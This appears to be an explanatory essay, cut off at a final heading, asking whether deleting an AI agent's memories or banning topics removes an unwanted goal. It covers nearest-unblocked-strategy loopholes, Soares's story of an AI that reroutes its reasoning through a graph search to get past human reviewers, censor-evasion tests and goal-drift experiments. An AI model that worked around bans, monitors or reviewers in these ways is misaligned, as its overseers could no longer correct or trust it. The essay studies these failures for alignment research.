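# Can an AI be made to drop a goal by deleting its memories or banning topics?

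## What removing a goal from an AI would mean

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, to choose the steps it takes to complete a task. The model reads the instructions, calls tools such as a web browser or a code editor, reads the results and picks the next step. If an agent pursues an outcome its operators do not want, two obvious remedies are to delete its memories of the goal or to forbid it to think about certain topics.

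It is reasonable to think that deleting an AI agent's memories or banning topics could make it drop a goal. Much of what an agent carries from one day to the next is stored in ordinary files, and it cannot read a file that no longer exists. People, too, miss appointments they have forgotten. A ban could work because a plan with many steps needs attention along the way, and current agents do much of their planning in written text, where a filter can catch the words. Both methods treat a goal as a thought that can be deleted from storage or kept out of use. Whether removing or blocking the thought also removes the goal depends on where the agent stores information and on what a goal is.

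### Where an agent keeps things

A language-model agent holds information in its weights, in its activations, in the text it is reading and in notes outside the network.

A model's *weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, that it uses to turn input into output. Training adjusts the weights, and they stay the same between sessions until someone trains the model again. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* explains that in the first phase of training, a model learns to predict how a document continues. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes AI assistants as "grown" through training, unlike normal software. No line of code specifies what the assistant will pursue, so a goal can't be removed by deleting one.

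*Activations* are the numbers the network computes from its weights and a particular input. During a conversation, software often keeps some of them in a key-value cache to avoid computing them twice, and discards them later.

A model's *context window* is the limited stretch of text it can process at once. It holds the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, the results from tools and the model's own written reasoning. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, likens it to human working memory. A new session starts with a window containing only the instructions and whatever else the software loads.

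*External notes* are files or databases that the agent can write to and consult. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Memory tool* describes a typical arrangement. The model can create, edit and delete files in a directory that persists between sessions. The model has a standard instruction to check this directory before doing anything else, and to assume that its context window might be reset at any moment. The operator's software carries out every file request, so the operator can also delete any of the files.

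Weights and external notes outlast a session, while activations and context normally do not. The two lasting stores differ greatly in how well they support deletion. *Learning to Remember*, a survey of memory designs by Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), rates external stores strongest on permissions and deletion logs, and memory inside the network weakest on auditing and deletion, because information there is harder to locate.

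Information can move between these places, so deleting it from one may not remove it from the others. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that retrieved documents affect a model only once the software has copied them into the context window. The same is true of notes, so an agent that read a note this morning may still have its contents in context after someone deletes the file. An agent can also write new notes based on old ones. Du gives the example of an assistant whose user corrected the date format on three different days, from which it may form a general record that the user prefers day before month. Deleting the three entries would leave the general record in place. Information from notes can also be moved into the weights. *Route to Remember* (2026) describes training a model to store its memory of a user there instead of in text.

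Du also gives a compact formula for how an agent acts, which shows what deletion touches. Without its time index it reads

a = π_θ(x, R(M, x), g)

Here a is the next action, and π_θ is the model's way of choosing it, which depends on the weights θ. The current input is x, M is the stored memory, R(M, x) is what the agent retrieves from that memory for this input, and g is the set of active goals. Deleting every record empties M but leaves the weights, the input and g in place. In a real agent these parts are less clearly separate, since g may be just a sentence in the prompt or in a note, and deletion can then remove it.

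### Goals and motives

A *goal* is an outcome that a system's choices tend to bring about across varied circumstances, whether or not it is written out anywhere inside the system. For example, a coding agent might have the goal of making a set of automated tests pass. It repairs the code where it can. If the repair is hard, it may edit the tests, and if it can't edit them, it may look for a way to skip them. The evidence for the goal is that the agent changes its methods to suit the circumstances but keeps working toward the same outcome.

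*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes the way goals combine with new knowledge as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. Psychologists test for this by changing an animal's surroundings. If experimenters move the water in a maze and a rat soon stops running to the old spot, they credit it with a goal, whereas continuing to run there suggests habit.

Not everyone accepts that AI systems have goals to be found. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) contrasts accounts that infer goals from behaviour with accounts that look for them in distinct internal states, and concludes that neither gives an objective measurement. On this view, a claim about a system's goal only describes how well some formal model fits the system. The objection partly applies to the behavioural definition too, because someone has to choose which circumstances to vary.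 But that definition is useful here because it does not assume that a goal sits in one spot and could be cut out. It requires wide testing, because a system with unwanted internal goals could behave well whenever doing so served those goals, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns. The tests therefore have to include circumstances in which good behaviour does not serve those goals.

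A *motive* is an internal cause that repeatedly inclines a system towards one kind of action. Several motives can contribute to one goal, but a motive can also exist without serving any goal. For example, a chatbot may tend to agree with whoever is talking to it without steering the conversation towards any particular outcome. A motive's *source* is whatever produces the motive again after someone has blocked it, such as a reward signal, the training data, a learned disposition or a fact about the task.

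Some goals are ends and others are means. An agent with a large analysis to finish may try to get access to more computers only because the analysis would go faster. Removing the analysis would remove that reason for seeking access. Removing only the idea of seeking access would leave the reason in place, and the agent could arrive at the same idea again or at a substitute. A means can also become an end over time. People who save for a house sometimes keep saving long after they have bought it because they have come to like saving. Training could likewise give an AI system a disposition towards a step that began as a means.

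For deletion, it matters more whether a goal is written in text, as when a developer's prompt tells an agent to increase sales, or exists only as a disposition spread through the weights. The essay *Seven sources of goals in LLM agents* traces some goals to the human writing used in the first phase of training, some to later training, and others to the developer's prompt or to conclusions the agent reaches in its own written reasoning. According to the essay, language models mostly did what their prompts told them to. Where that holds, changing a sentence in the prompt may be enough, but it won't remove a disposition that was already in the weights.

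Deleting records is most promising in a mixed case, where a goal depends on both a basic value and a stored belief. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that a new belief can change what a system in effect pursues, even when its basic values stay the same. For example, a child might become a vegetarian after learning that meat comes from killing animals. Similarly, an agent trained to help people might conclude that some AI systems count as people, store that conclusion in a note, and start helping those systems too. Deleting the note could undo the change, at least until the agent reaches the same conclusion again.

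### What an intervention can act on

An attempt to remove a goal from an AI could act on its records, the topics it may consider, its internal representations or the source of its motive. Suppose a parcel driver cuts through a private road because his firm pays him by the parcel, and the road's owner complains. The firm could tear the pages about the road out of his logbook, order him never to mention or consider the road, or, if it had the means, remove his knowledge of the road from his head. It could also change the source of his motive by paying him by the hour.

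A *record* is stored information about past events or plans, such as the agent's notes, a database entry or the text the agent is currently reading. Deleting records takes the least effort of any intervention and is the easiest to verify, provided the operator finds every copy.

A *topic ban* is a rule, filter or instruction that forbids a system from mentioning or considering a subject. Its aim is *suppression*, which means keeping a thought or piece of knowledge from affecting output while it remains in the system. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning research, suppression can act on the model's input, its activations or the scores from which it picks its next word. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a filter against images of Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman, and has probably learned to do so from images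 of him. The system around the model therefore keeps the concept even if the model loses it.

An *internal representation* is the pattern in the network that encodes an idea. *Erasure* means removing information so that nobody can read it from the system and the system can no longer use it. Changing how a network encodes a goal does not by itself erase the goal, because different encodings can represent the same goal. Abel and Ho describe a standard result of decision theory that the utility functions u and 2u + 3 assign different numbers to outcomes but express the same preferences, even between gambles.

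Researchers use two main tools at this level. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on inputs with and without a concept to detect that concept in a network's activations. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. If it fails, the information may still be there in a form that this kind of probe can't find. *Steering* changes the activations while the network runs. It replaces h, the list of activations at some layer, with h + αv, where v is a direction associated with a concept. A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α weakens it. Steering doesn't change the weights, so its effect ends when the steering stops.

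*Fine-tuning* goes further and changes the weights themselves, so its effects carry over to every later session. Developers train a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Many methods of *unlearning*, which aims to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain data, are special kinds of fine-tuning.

The *source of the motive* is the hardest of the four targets to pin down because it may lie outside the network. For many AI systems it includes *reinforcement learning*, a form of training in which the model tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and has its weights changed to make the rewarded actions more likely. In the usual formulation, as Abel and Ho describe it, the agent's goal is to maximise the expected sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The designer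 specifies that goal, but the trained model may pursue something else, and the disposition that the reward has left in its weights remains after training ends.

### Four standards of success

People who say that an AI has lost an idea may mean very different things by it. Four standards, from the weakest to the most demanding, keep the claims apart:

- **Not expressed.** Under ordinary use, the idea shows up in neither the system's words nor its actions.
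- **Not represented.** Nobody can read the idea from the system's activations, with a probe or by other means.
- **Not recoverable by further training.** A little extra training does not bring the idea back any faster than it would teach the idea to a system that never had it. The check for this is a *relearning test*.
- **Not re-derived.** The system does not reach the idea again by reasoning from what remains.

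After the warning, the driver stops talking about the private road and avoids it whenever a supervisor rides along, but he still knows every bend. Some years later, when he is working a different round, he can't recall anything about the road when a colleague asks. Yet after a single trip he remembers the gate and the loose gravel, far sooner than a newcomer would learn them. A new driver on the old round who has never heard of the road has nothing to remember, but if he has a map and is paid by the parcel, he will probably find it within the week.

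Banning a topic may fail to meet even the weakest standard for removing a goal, since an AI can stop mentioning the goal and still pursue it. Showing that an AI meets a stronger standard requires a different kind of evidence. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) argues that, for image classifiers, tests that look only at a model's output cannot distinguish deleted information from information that is still stored but suppressed.

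The standards have a precedent in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes behavioural suppression, a weakened internal representation and true forgetting. A model has truly forgotten when it is equivalent to one trained from scratch without the unwanted data. *Position* (2026), a paper on loose uses of the word "unlearning", defines the term as approximate equivalence of this kind, and accepts that the model must also lose any ability it gained from that data. Under this definition, the model can keep whatever the retrained one could work out for itself.

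That is why a further standard is necessary. Bogen and colleagues note that a model retrained without a particular phone number might still produce it from what it has learned about other numbers. Such a retrained model is the best result unlearning can achieve, so even perfect unlearning can fail to prevent re-derivation. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that facts with many connections are especially easy to re-derive, since models can often rebuild them through other chains of reasoning.

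All four standards measure whether an idea has been removed, but a system can have an idea without having it as a goal. A driver paid by the hour can still describe the private road, so he fails the first standard, even though the road's owner no longer has anything to complain about. Some knowledge, such as how to design a dangerous virus, is itself hazardous and must be removed. For an unwanted goal, the test is what the system does when the idea is available and would be useful.

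## Why a blocked plan can be worked out again

A system that has lost an idea can sometimes get it back the way it got it in the first place, by thinking about its task. The argument that this can defeat both deletion and bans has four premises:

1. The system picks its actions by the results it expects from them.
2. It is a fact about the world that the forbidden action would help bring about those results.
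3. A system that reasons well about many subjects can discover such facts from other things it knows.
4. A ban covers only the descriptions of the action that its authors foresaw.

If all four premises hold, a capable enough system will tend to return to the forbidden action, or to a substitute the ban does not cover, as long as it seeks the same results and the action still produces them. The argument against deletion needs only the first three premises, but the argument against bans also needs the fourth, because a ban is still in force when the idea returns and could stop it again. The system does not have to resent the intervention or remember that it ever had the idea.

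### A toy example

Imagine an agent that runs a warehouse. Its operator scores it on parcels dispatched per hour and expects every parcel to go through a safety scan. The agent has three options. Skipping the scan gives 10 parcels an hour, scanning one label per pallet of eight parcels gives 9.5, and scanning every parcel gives 7. If A is the set of options and s(a) is the score of option a, the agent's choice a* is

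a* = argmax s(a), over all a in A

where "argmax" means the option with the highest score. The operator dislikes the result and tries three remedies, each applied to the original set-up.

| | Original set-up | Skipping banned | Record of skipping deleted | Only scanned parcels count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the scan | 10 | barred | 10 | 0 |
| Scan one label per pallet | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 1.2 |
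| Scan every parcel | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Agent's choice | skip the scan | one label per pallet | skip the scan | scan every parcel |

A ban removes a set B from the options, so the agent now picks

a* = argmax s(a), over all a in A that are not in B

If B contains only skipping, the agent scans one label per pallet. The ban slows it by half a parcel an hour, whereas scanning every parcel would slow it by three. Seven in eight parcels still leave without a scan.

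Suppose instead that the agent had written itself a note that skipping works well, and the operator deletes the note. Neither A nor s has changed. The agent may behave better for a while, because it can choose only among options that occur to it. But it also keeps a log of how long each step takes, which it needs for planning shifts. At 7 parcels an hour, each parcel takes about 8.6 minutes, and according to the log, the scan accounts for 2.6 of them. Without the scan, each parcel would take 6 minutes and the agent could handle 10 an hour, so it can work out again from the log that skipping works well.

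The last remedy changes the score, s, so that unscanned parcels no longer count. Skipping scans then earns nothing, and the pallet method gets credit for only one parcel in eight. Scanning every parcel now scores highest, so this remedy works against the pallet method even if the operator never thought of it. The new score may have gaps of its own, for instance if the agent can register a scan without making one.

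### Nearest unblocked strategy

What happened after the ban is usually called "nearest unblocked strategy", after the title of an article about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) on the reference website Arbital. If an AI ranks X highest and its programmers penalize X, the AI may well choose X′ next, the option most like X that does not trigger the penalty.

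In Arbital's example, an AI has the goal of making people happy. At first it organises files and tells jokes. As it grows more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers subtract 100 points for that, and it turns to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the prohibited list, and it considers inventing a new one. After later patches, it plans to build a separate machine to administer the drug, then to pay people to administer it, then to advertise it for voluntary use. After one more patch, it goes back to helping landladies with the rubbish, and all seems well. Eventually it becomes too capable for the programmers to edit against its will, and it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

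On round i, the AI ranks outcomes by a utility function Uᵢ. The programmers dislike its best available option, Xᵢ, so they add a penalty Pᵢ, which gives a new function Uᵢ₊₁. The AI then behaves acceptably until its range of options next expands. The best option under Uᵢ₊₁ is now Xᵢ₊₁, which differs from Xᵢ only enough to escape Pᵢ. In the warehouse, the loophole was there from the start and a supervisor would notice it within a day. But when a loophole opens only after the system has become more capable, its good behaviour up to then is weak evidence that the ban works.

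According to Arbital, the problem arises only under three conditions. First, the AI has to be conducting some kind of search, so that when one option is blocked it may find another that meets the same criterion. Second, the setting has to be too rich for the programmers to list every near-equivalent of what they have blocked. A rule against playing in the centre square works in tic-tac-toe because anyone can check that none of the other eight squares is equivalent. Third, the programmers have to lack an exact definition of what they want. Nobody can list all the good moves in chess, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning and so doesn't need endless patches. By these conditions the toy warehouse is an easy case, since an operator can solve it by banning both shortcuts, whereas a real warehouse offers more than three ways to move a parcel.

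Arbital argues that a phrase like "and nothing else of that sort", which programmers might add to a ban, is short only for creatures who already share the relevant values. People have a single word for "poisonous", but the set of molecules it covers has an extremely complicated boundary. An AI that fully understood and shared what people mean by a bad option would hardly need the ban, and a few labelled examples are unlikely to convey that meaning to an AI that did not.

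People also exploit such gaps. When lawmakers outlaw a profitable practice, businesses often switch to the closest one that is still technically legal. Arbital concedes that humans obeying laws are a poor analogy for mathematical algorithms, but these cases do show the pattern in agents that meet the conditions.

It recommends reversing the list. Programmers would approve certain strategies and keep the AI within them, instead of allowing everything except what they have thought to forbid. In the warehouse, the operator would permit full scanning and nothing else. This closes the pallet loophole even if nobody foresaw it, but it also stops the agent from finding a better method that the operator would have welcomed.

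### Deep deceptiveness

The pallet method is a different act from skipping the scan, but a system might also arrive at the forbidden act itself by describing it in a way that nobody considered when writing the ban. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, argued this in his 2023 essay "Deep Deceptiveness".

In one thought experiment, an AI is designing a new kind of bacterium and sends instructions to a laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it so thoroughly against deception that any thought resembling deception shuts down. Long instructions are delayed because people review them. The AI cannot think about how to avoid the review, but it can notice the delays and treat them like any other obstacle. When its reasoning about them keeps stalling, it tries a method that has worked on other problems, which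 is to translate the situation into an abstract graph, a set of points joined by weighted lines, and search for a solution there. The search produces a schedule in which a dozen smaller requests go out first and the long one follows on a particular weekday. In effect, the AI has worked out how to get past the reviewers. The learned block on deceptive thoughts never applied to graphs, and extending it to them might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or route network traffic.

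Soares calls the details fanciful and does not expect a real system to think like this. He uses the story to show how steps that are each useful and innocent can together amount to deception. On his account, the AI deceives its operators because doing so would in fact advance its objectives, and it is a general-purpose system for exploiting helpful facts. Developers can train it to avoid openly deceptive thoughts with little loss of ability, but training it not to look at a problem from another angle would make it far less capable.

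The same could happen in the warehouse. Suppose a filter catches every mention of skipping the safety scan. While doing its ordinary job of shortening queues, the agent models the conveyor as a chain of numbered stations with waiting times. It finds that throughput peaks when the time at station four, which is the scanner, is zero.

Soares allows for two solutions. Developers could make the troublesome fact false, so that deceiving the operators would not help, however carefully the AI considered it. The warehouse operator did this on a small scale by no longer counting unscanned parcels. Alternatively, developers could ensure that the AI never combines its thoughts in a way that leads it to notice and exploit the fact. He thinks this would take far more understanding of the AI's workings than people expect when they propose simply to penalise deception, though he does not call it impossible.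 Developers would probably also have to approve in advance the subjects the AI thinks about, and have experts review any new combination of ideas that suddenly raised the AI's expected success.

Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, another research non-profit, read a draft and objected that researchers who want non-deceptive AI mostly hope to train it to report its internal workings faithfully. He thought they would find the story more compelling if it showed that plan failing. He also thought the story described an AI that does not understand the consequences of its own actions, a problem his organisation was already considering. Soares replied that he had met researchers at major laboratories who did seem to think that penalising deception might be enough. He added that faithful reporting has a similar problem, because an AI can understand its own internals and still not care to report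 them.

Xu's objection narrows the argument, which applies most strongly to schemes that penalise recognisable thoughts, such as topic bans. Xu also asked why the nearest way round the block would be something as exotic as a graph search rather than something far more mundane, and Soares accepted this as a fair question. A mundane workaround would be easier for the AI to find, but the AI's developers would also be more likely to think of it first.

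### Marking off a topic

Even some pessimists expect a solution to AI alignment to rely mostly on topic bans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, doubts that anyone will solve alignment in time. In a dialogue with the researcher Richard Ngo published in 2021, he expected the first deployable solution, if there ever was one, to be 98% not thinking about topics that are close to dangerous inventions and not strictly needed for the task. The other 2% would be thinking about a dangerous topic without coming up with a lethal strategy. A reader's comment on the dialogue quotes this passage and gives three reasons why it is hard to keep a mind off a topic.

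One reason is entanglement, which means that thinking about one thing often involves thinking about another. This happens when one causes the other, when they are the same object (a computer is usually also a lot of wires), when they serve the same purpose, or when they work in similar ways. The warehouse agent has to schedule maintenance for the scanner and staff to run it. It can't do either without considering how long scans take, and that can easily lead it to consider what would happen without scans.

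A system that thinks hard about permitted subjects also invents and refines ways of thinking that make forbidden subjects easier to reason about. The graph method in Soares's story is an example, since the AI had honed it on games and network routing.

The remaining difficulty is specifying the forbidden thoughts without prompting them. The specification must also hold up across contexts and across different ways of dividing up the subject. An instruction never to consider skipping the safety scan introduces the idea to an agent that might not have thought of it. Experiments are needed to determine how far such instructions backfire in language models. An external filter partly avoids the problem because the model never needs to see the list, but the filter must still recognise the topic in every form it could take, including station four.

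The comment proposes measuring entanglement with a relearning test. Researchers would train a network to classify images while also training it so that a probe could not tell two of the categories apart. They would then drop the restriction and measure how much more training the network needed to learn the distinction. If the categories are entangled with everything else the network has learned, it should need little.

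Yudkowsky limits the ban to topics that the task does not need. An agent that books couriers doesn't need virology, and nothing in its ordinary work will lead it there, but it does need some notion of what is slowing it down. Entanglement is therefore a much weaker objection to banning a remote subject than to banning an obvious shortcut in the agent's own job.

### The case for blocking thoughts

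James Lucassen's *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) gives the most developed defence of relying on an AI never having certain thoughts. In what Lucassen calls value-reflection, a thinker finds conflicts between its values and resolves them by revising or dropping some of those values. He calls alignment *reflective* if it is meant to survive any amount of value-reflection, and *unreflective* otherwise. If an AI's alignment is unreflective, some "forbidden thoughts" would turn it against its purpose, and developers have to keep it from thinking them.

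Lucassen's best guess is that unreflective alignment is the more promising aim, and he thinks most current work already pursues it. He says, half-jokingly, that an AI that would want to kill everyone if it thought about it is probably fine as long as it doesn't think about it. Nobody could correct values that survive all reflection once they are in place, so developers would have to get them almost exactly right. An AI that reliably accepted correction, even after reflecting, would probably need a precise and fragile arrangement of preferences. Unreflective alignment doesn't require such precision and comes in degrees. Developers build up a strong tendency towards good behaviour and try to make it last long enough.

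Lucassen's approach answers the four-premise argument without denying any premise outright. The argument concludes that a capable system will tend to reach the forbidden idea, but the approach only requires that the system not reach it while doing useful work.

He also raises a serious worry about his own approach. Long tasks require what he calls stepping back, or dropping a strategy that no longer looks promising and returning to the higher-level goal to choose another. A system has to do this sometimes, or it would follow one strategy forever, but not so often that it makes no progress on any. Because the skill is useful in almost everything, from proving theorems to finding a light switch in the dark, he expects AI systems to learn a very general version of it. The most efficient version is to step back exactly when doing so would change what the system does next. If an AI follows instructions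 only because it has never examined its reasons for following them, stepping back would change what it does, so a general habit of stepping back would lead it to examine those reasons.

The argument works only if long tasks require stepping back, that skill generalises, it leads AI systems to reflect on their values, and that reflection undoes their alignment. Lucassen doubts that all four are true. He also notes that people step back well enough to handle small tasks but are notoriously bad at questioning their highest priorities at the right time, and spend years on default paths or on goals that no longer serve their original purpose. If AI systems are similar, a limited ability to read their thoughts and interrupt them might keep them aligned up to the level of a very able human, and possibly beyond.

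One commenter replied that people do often leave a default path, and that they usually reconsider because an approach has failed. The commenter argued that plans for a whole life seldom fail obviously, so people seldom reconsider them, whereas an AI doing hard research would fail all the time. Lucassen agreed that this significantly weakened the analogy. He had been about to answer that his own research failures had never made him question whether to do research at all, but then realised that they had.

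He thought this meant developers would have more dangerous attempts to catch, but he did not consider the point fatal. The approach would fail if the AI put more and more effort into removing the block, until it either succeeded or was useless for anything else. To reduce the risk, he suggested training an agent to notice its recent mistakes quickly but to be slow to revisit much older decisions, and restarting it when it got stuck. The commenter objected that an agent unable to notice old mistakes would never be more than moderately good at solving problems. That limitation may be acceptable in a warehouse, but probably not in original research, which much of this debate is about.

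The human evidence also supports some bans better than others. Lucassen's forbidden thoughts are about whether to keep following instructions at all, which an agent doing routine work has little reason to ask. But the warehouse agent's forbidden thought is about a means to its goal, and it has a reason to look for a means whenever a shift is slow.

### Does the system want only one thing?

Several commenters replying to Soares rejected the assumption, made in the argument so far, that the AI has a single aim, which the ban obstructs. One agreed that an aversion to deceptive thoughts would lose to an intelligent pursuit of the main goal, but argued that if developers could give the AI an equally strong desire to be honest, which it endorsed on reflection, it would use its intelligence for honesty too. For example, it would check its plans for ways they might mislead someone. Another pointed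 out that deception is a relation between the AI and a person, so the AI could treat it as a bad consequence and avoid it through ordinary planning, without a filter on its thoughts.

The first commenter gave the utility function log(A) + log(B), where A and B are the quantities the AI cares about, to show that two desires can coexist stably. It ranks options in the same order as the product A × B, so the AI has a reason not to let either quantity fall to zero. In the warehouse, let A be parcels per hour and B the share of them that go through the scanner. The product is then 10 × 0 = 0 for skipping the scan, 9.5 × ⅛ ≈ 1.2 for one label per pallet, and 7 × 1 = 7 for full scanning. These are the same numbers the operator got by counting only scanned parcels. An agent that ranks options this way would also reject the plan for station four, provided it understood what the plan did, because it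 judges plans by what happens to the parcels, not by how the plans are worded.

How to give an AI a desire for honesty remains an open question. A critic in the same exchange argued that penalising deceptive thoughts mostly trains an AI to flinch away from them. In the critic's view, "invent this device" is a specific goal, while "do not deceive" rules out a broad category with unclear boundaries, and an AI that reflects on its flinches is more likely to treat them as obstacles than to adopt them as values. The defender saw no reason why the desire for honesty must give way to the other goal, but admitted that he did not have a reliable way to create it. He thought it plausible that rewards work better than punishments.

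A more basic doubt is whether AI systems maximise anything. In a discussion below the Arbital article, a commenter named Paul wrote that nobody sensible would build a system to maximise X and use an ad hoc penalty to exclude some bad solutions, because the design looks doomed from the start. Advanced systems may not pursue explicitly represented goals at all. Someone replied that the disagreement was over whether advanced agents will maximise anything over a rich set of options, and predicted that they will.

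Evidence from current models gives the doubters some support. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tested the moral verdicts of frontier models for four structural features, including stability and a response that rises with the stakes. No model had all four in all three scenarios. Scores in individual scenarios ranged from 0.19 to 1.00, and the same model could score at the top of the scale in one scenario and near the bottom in another. Such uneven results don't look like those of a system that always picks the best action according to one fixed set of values.

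The result supports bans less than it might seem to. A model can respond inconsistently to moral dilemmas and still keep trying to make a set of tests pass. A model that behaves inconsistently may also follow a ban in one setting and ignore it in the next. Arbital's condition doesn't require full maximisation, only a search that can find a near-equivalent of the blocked plan. An agent that tries a command, reads the error message and tries another is already searching in that sense.

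The remaining premises can also fail. If the forbidden action barely helps, or every substitute for it is worse than honest work, the system loses little from a ban and has little to gain by looking for a way around it. Deletion may last if the system lacks the facts it would need to rebuild the plan, although language models have inferred facts that researchers censored from their training data. A ban can cover every option if people can list them all, as in tic-tac-toe.

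### Testing a blocked thought

Lucassen proposed a way to measure how persistently current AI systems try to work around a block. Researchers would give a model a task that it can solve by a known method, then choose some steps that the method needs. Whenever one of those steps appeared in the model's written reasoning, a censor would discard that text and make the model generate it again. The researchers would then measure how often the model still solved the task. To succeed, the model would have to detect the interference and find a way around it, perhaps by writing a number in words if the censor removes digits. A high success rate would therefore mean that the censor is unreliable. The test assumes that all the important reasoning appears in the text.

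He also wanted to know whether censoring a model for a long time makes it worse at long tasks in general. To keep an AI from realising one particular thing, developers might have to interfere with its ability to step back, which it also needs to catch ordinary mistakes.

No published study appears to have run the test in this form. The project led to a paper by Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), also titled *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, which developed preliminary evaluations of two other risk factors, unstable preferences and stepping back to reconsider priorities. Lucassen's later account of that year, *Retrospective*, suggests one reason such work is slow. The project was meant to measure high-level facts about how a model plans, but the results depended so much on the wording of the prompts that they were hard to trust.

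The closest experiment uses the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a target word without using certain forbidden words. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) tested two fairly small open models, Google's Gemma 3 4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, on 194 Italian game cards. They enforced the rules by instruction, by blocking the words during generation or, for Gemma only, by steering its activations away from the forbidden concepts. The game is easier than Lucassen's test in one important way, because the models were told from the start that their task was to get an idea across.

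With no restriction, 34.0% of Gemma's descriptions happened to obey the rules. An instruction raised this to 91.2%, and blocking the words and related words from the start raised it to 98.5%. With an instruction, gpt-oss-20b complied 97.4% of the time when it reasoned in writing before answering and 72.2% when it did not.

Banning words did not stop the descriptions from conveying the idea. Candussio and colleagues had models read each description and checked whether the start of the target word was among the ten likeliest guesses. The share of descriptions that passed this test stayed broadly stable as compliance rose, though it was low, never passing 25%. With Gemma as both describer and guesser, the share was 11.3% when the model was instructed to avoid the forbidden words and 17.0% when software forced it to backtrack whenever it produced one. The researchers suggest that a model barred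 from the obvious words may find more precise paraphrases, while an instructed model becomes overcautious and vague. A third method, steering, acted on concepts instead of words. Only about 56% of the steered descriptions obeyed the rules, yet the target was among the ten likeliest guesses for 21.1% of them, more often than with either of the other methods.

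## Erasing an agent's records of what it did and wanted

Deleting an agent's records leaves it free to consider anything but gives it less information to work from, whereas a topic ban keeps the records and restricts what the agent may do with them. Whether deletion also removes a goal depends on whether the agent needs those records to pursue it. This can be tested by running the same model on the same task with and without them. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 come close to this comparison, although their main purpose was to learn how agents go wrong.

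A goal that exists only as a sentence in a prompt is the easiest to remove. If an operator tells an agent to minimise the carbon emissions of a share portfolio, then deletes that instruction before the agent starts work, the goal is gone. Once the agent has worked towards the goal for a while, the transcript, the agent's notes and the portfolio also contain traces of it.

### Goals that form during a session

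*Goal drift* is an agent's gradual departure from the goal in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment firm. The agent traded shares each quarter, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions. Each share suited only one of these goals. The agent also received news articles and emails from stakeholders that put pressure on it to pursue the goal it had not been given, but none contained an order to switch.

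The main score compares two runs. Let φ be the share of the available money that the agent invests in line with its instructions, with φ_b for a baseline run without pressure and φ_e for the test run. Then

drift = φ_b − φ_e, or 0 if that is negative

An agent that invests 80% of its money correctly in the baseline and 60% under pressure has a drift score of 0.2. The researchers ran each test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, using 20 random seeds to vary details such as the choice of messages. When the prompt simply stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to seek profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions. A more forceful prompt, which called this the agent's "one and only" goal, nearly eliminated the drift.

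Drift returned in a harder test, even with the forceful prompt. The agent had to seek profit as a step towards its real goal of cutting emissions, then switch back to that goal once the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, some with 64 quarters of profit-seeking, though in the hardest conditions it was slightly slow to sell those it already held.

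Two further tests suggest that the transcript caused the drift. When the researchers replaced the record of the profit phase with a single repeated token of the same length, drift fell for almost every model. When they replaced only the agent's own replies and tool use with random strings, drift rose with the number of such replies, as it would if the agent were copying the pattern of its past behaviour. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. Still, the results are encouraging for deletion, because replacing the record removed much of the drift without changing the weights.

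An agent can also pick up a goal from a record that another agent wrote. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put newer models through the same simulation. Starting fresh, all of them kept to their goal for 30 quarters, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then gave the models the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had them continue it for ten more quarters, with ten seeds per experiment. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason in writing before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. Because these models hardly drifted without the transcript, deleting it before the handover should have prevented the problem.

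The effect depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the agent had to put insured patients first, while messages and deaths pushed it to treat the sickest first. Only Qwen3-235B kept a notable amount of the inherited drift. The experiment had only five seeds, and the researchers suspect sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio.

Menon and colleagues also found that removing the sentence that states a goal may not be enough to make a model drop it. They had each model seek profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote its instructions to make minimising emissions the goal, but left the transcript in place. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, although the reasoning version of Claude usually did. For models that fail to switch, an operator who changes the prompt should also clear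 the session.

Clearing the session does not undo what the agent has already done. In a test where models took over from GPT-4o mini after a change of goal, many invested new money correctly but kept shares that suited the old goal. A fresh agent would still find those shares in the portfolio and might reasonably assume they were part of the strategy.

### Goals that build up in lasting notes

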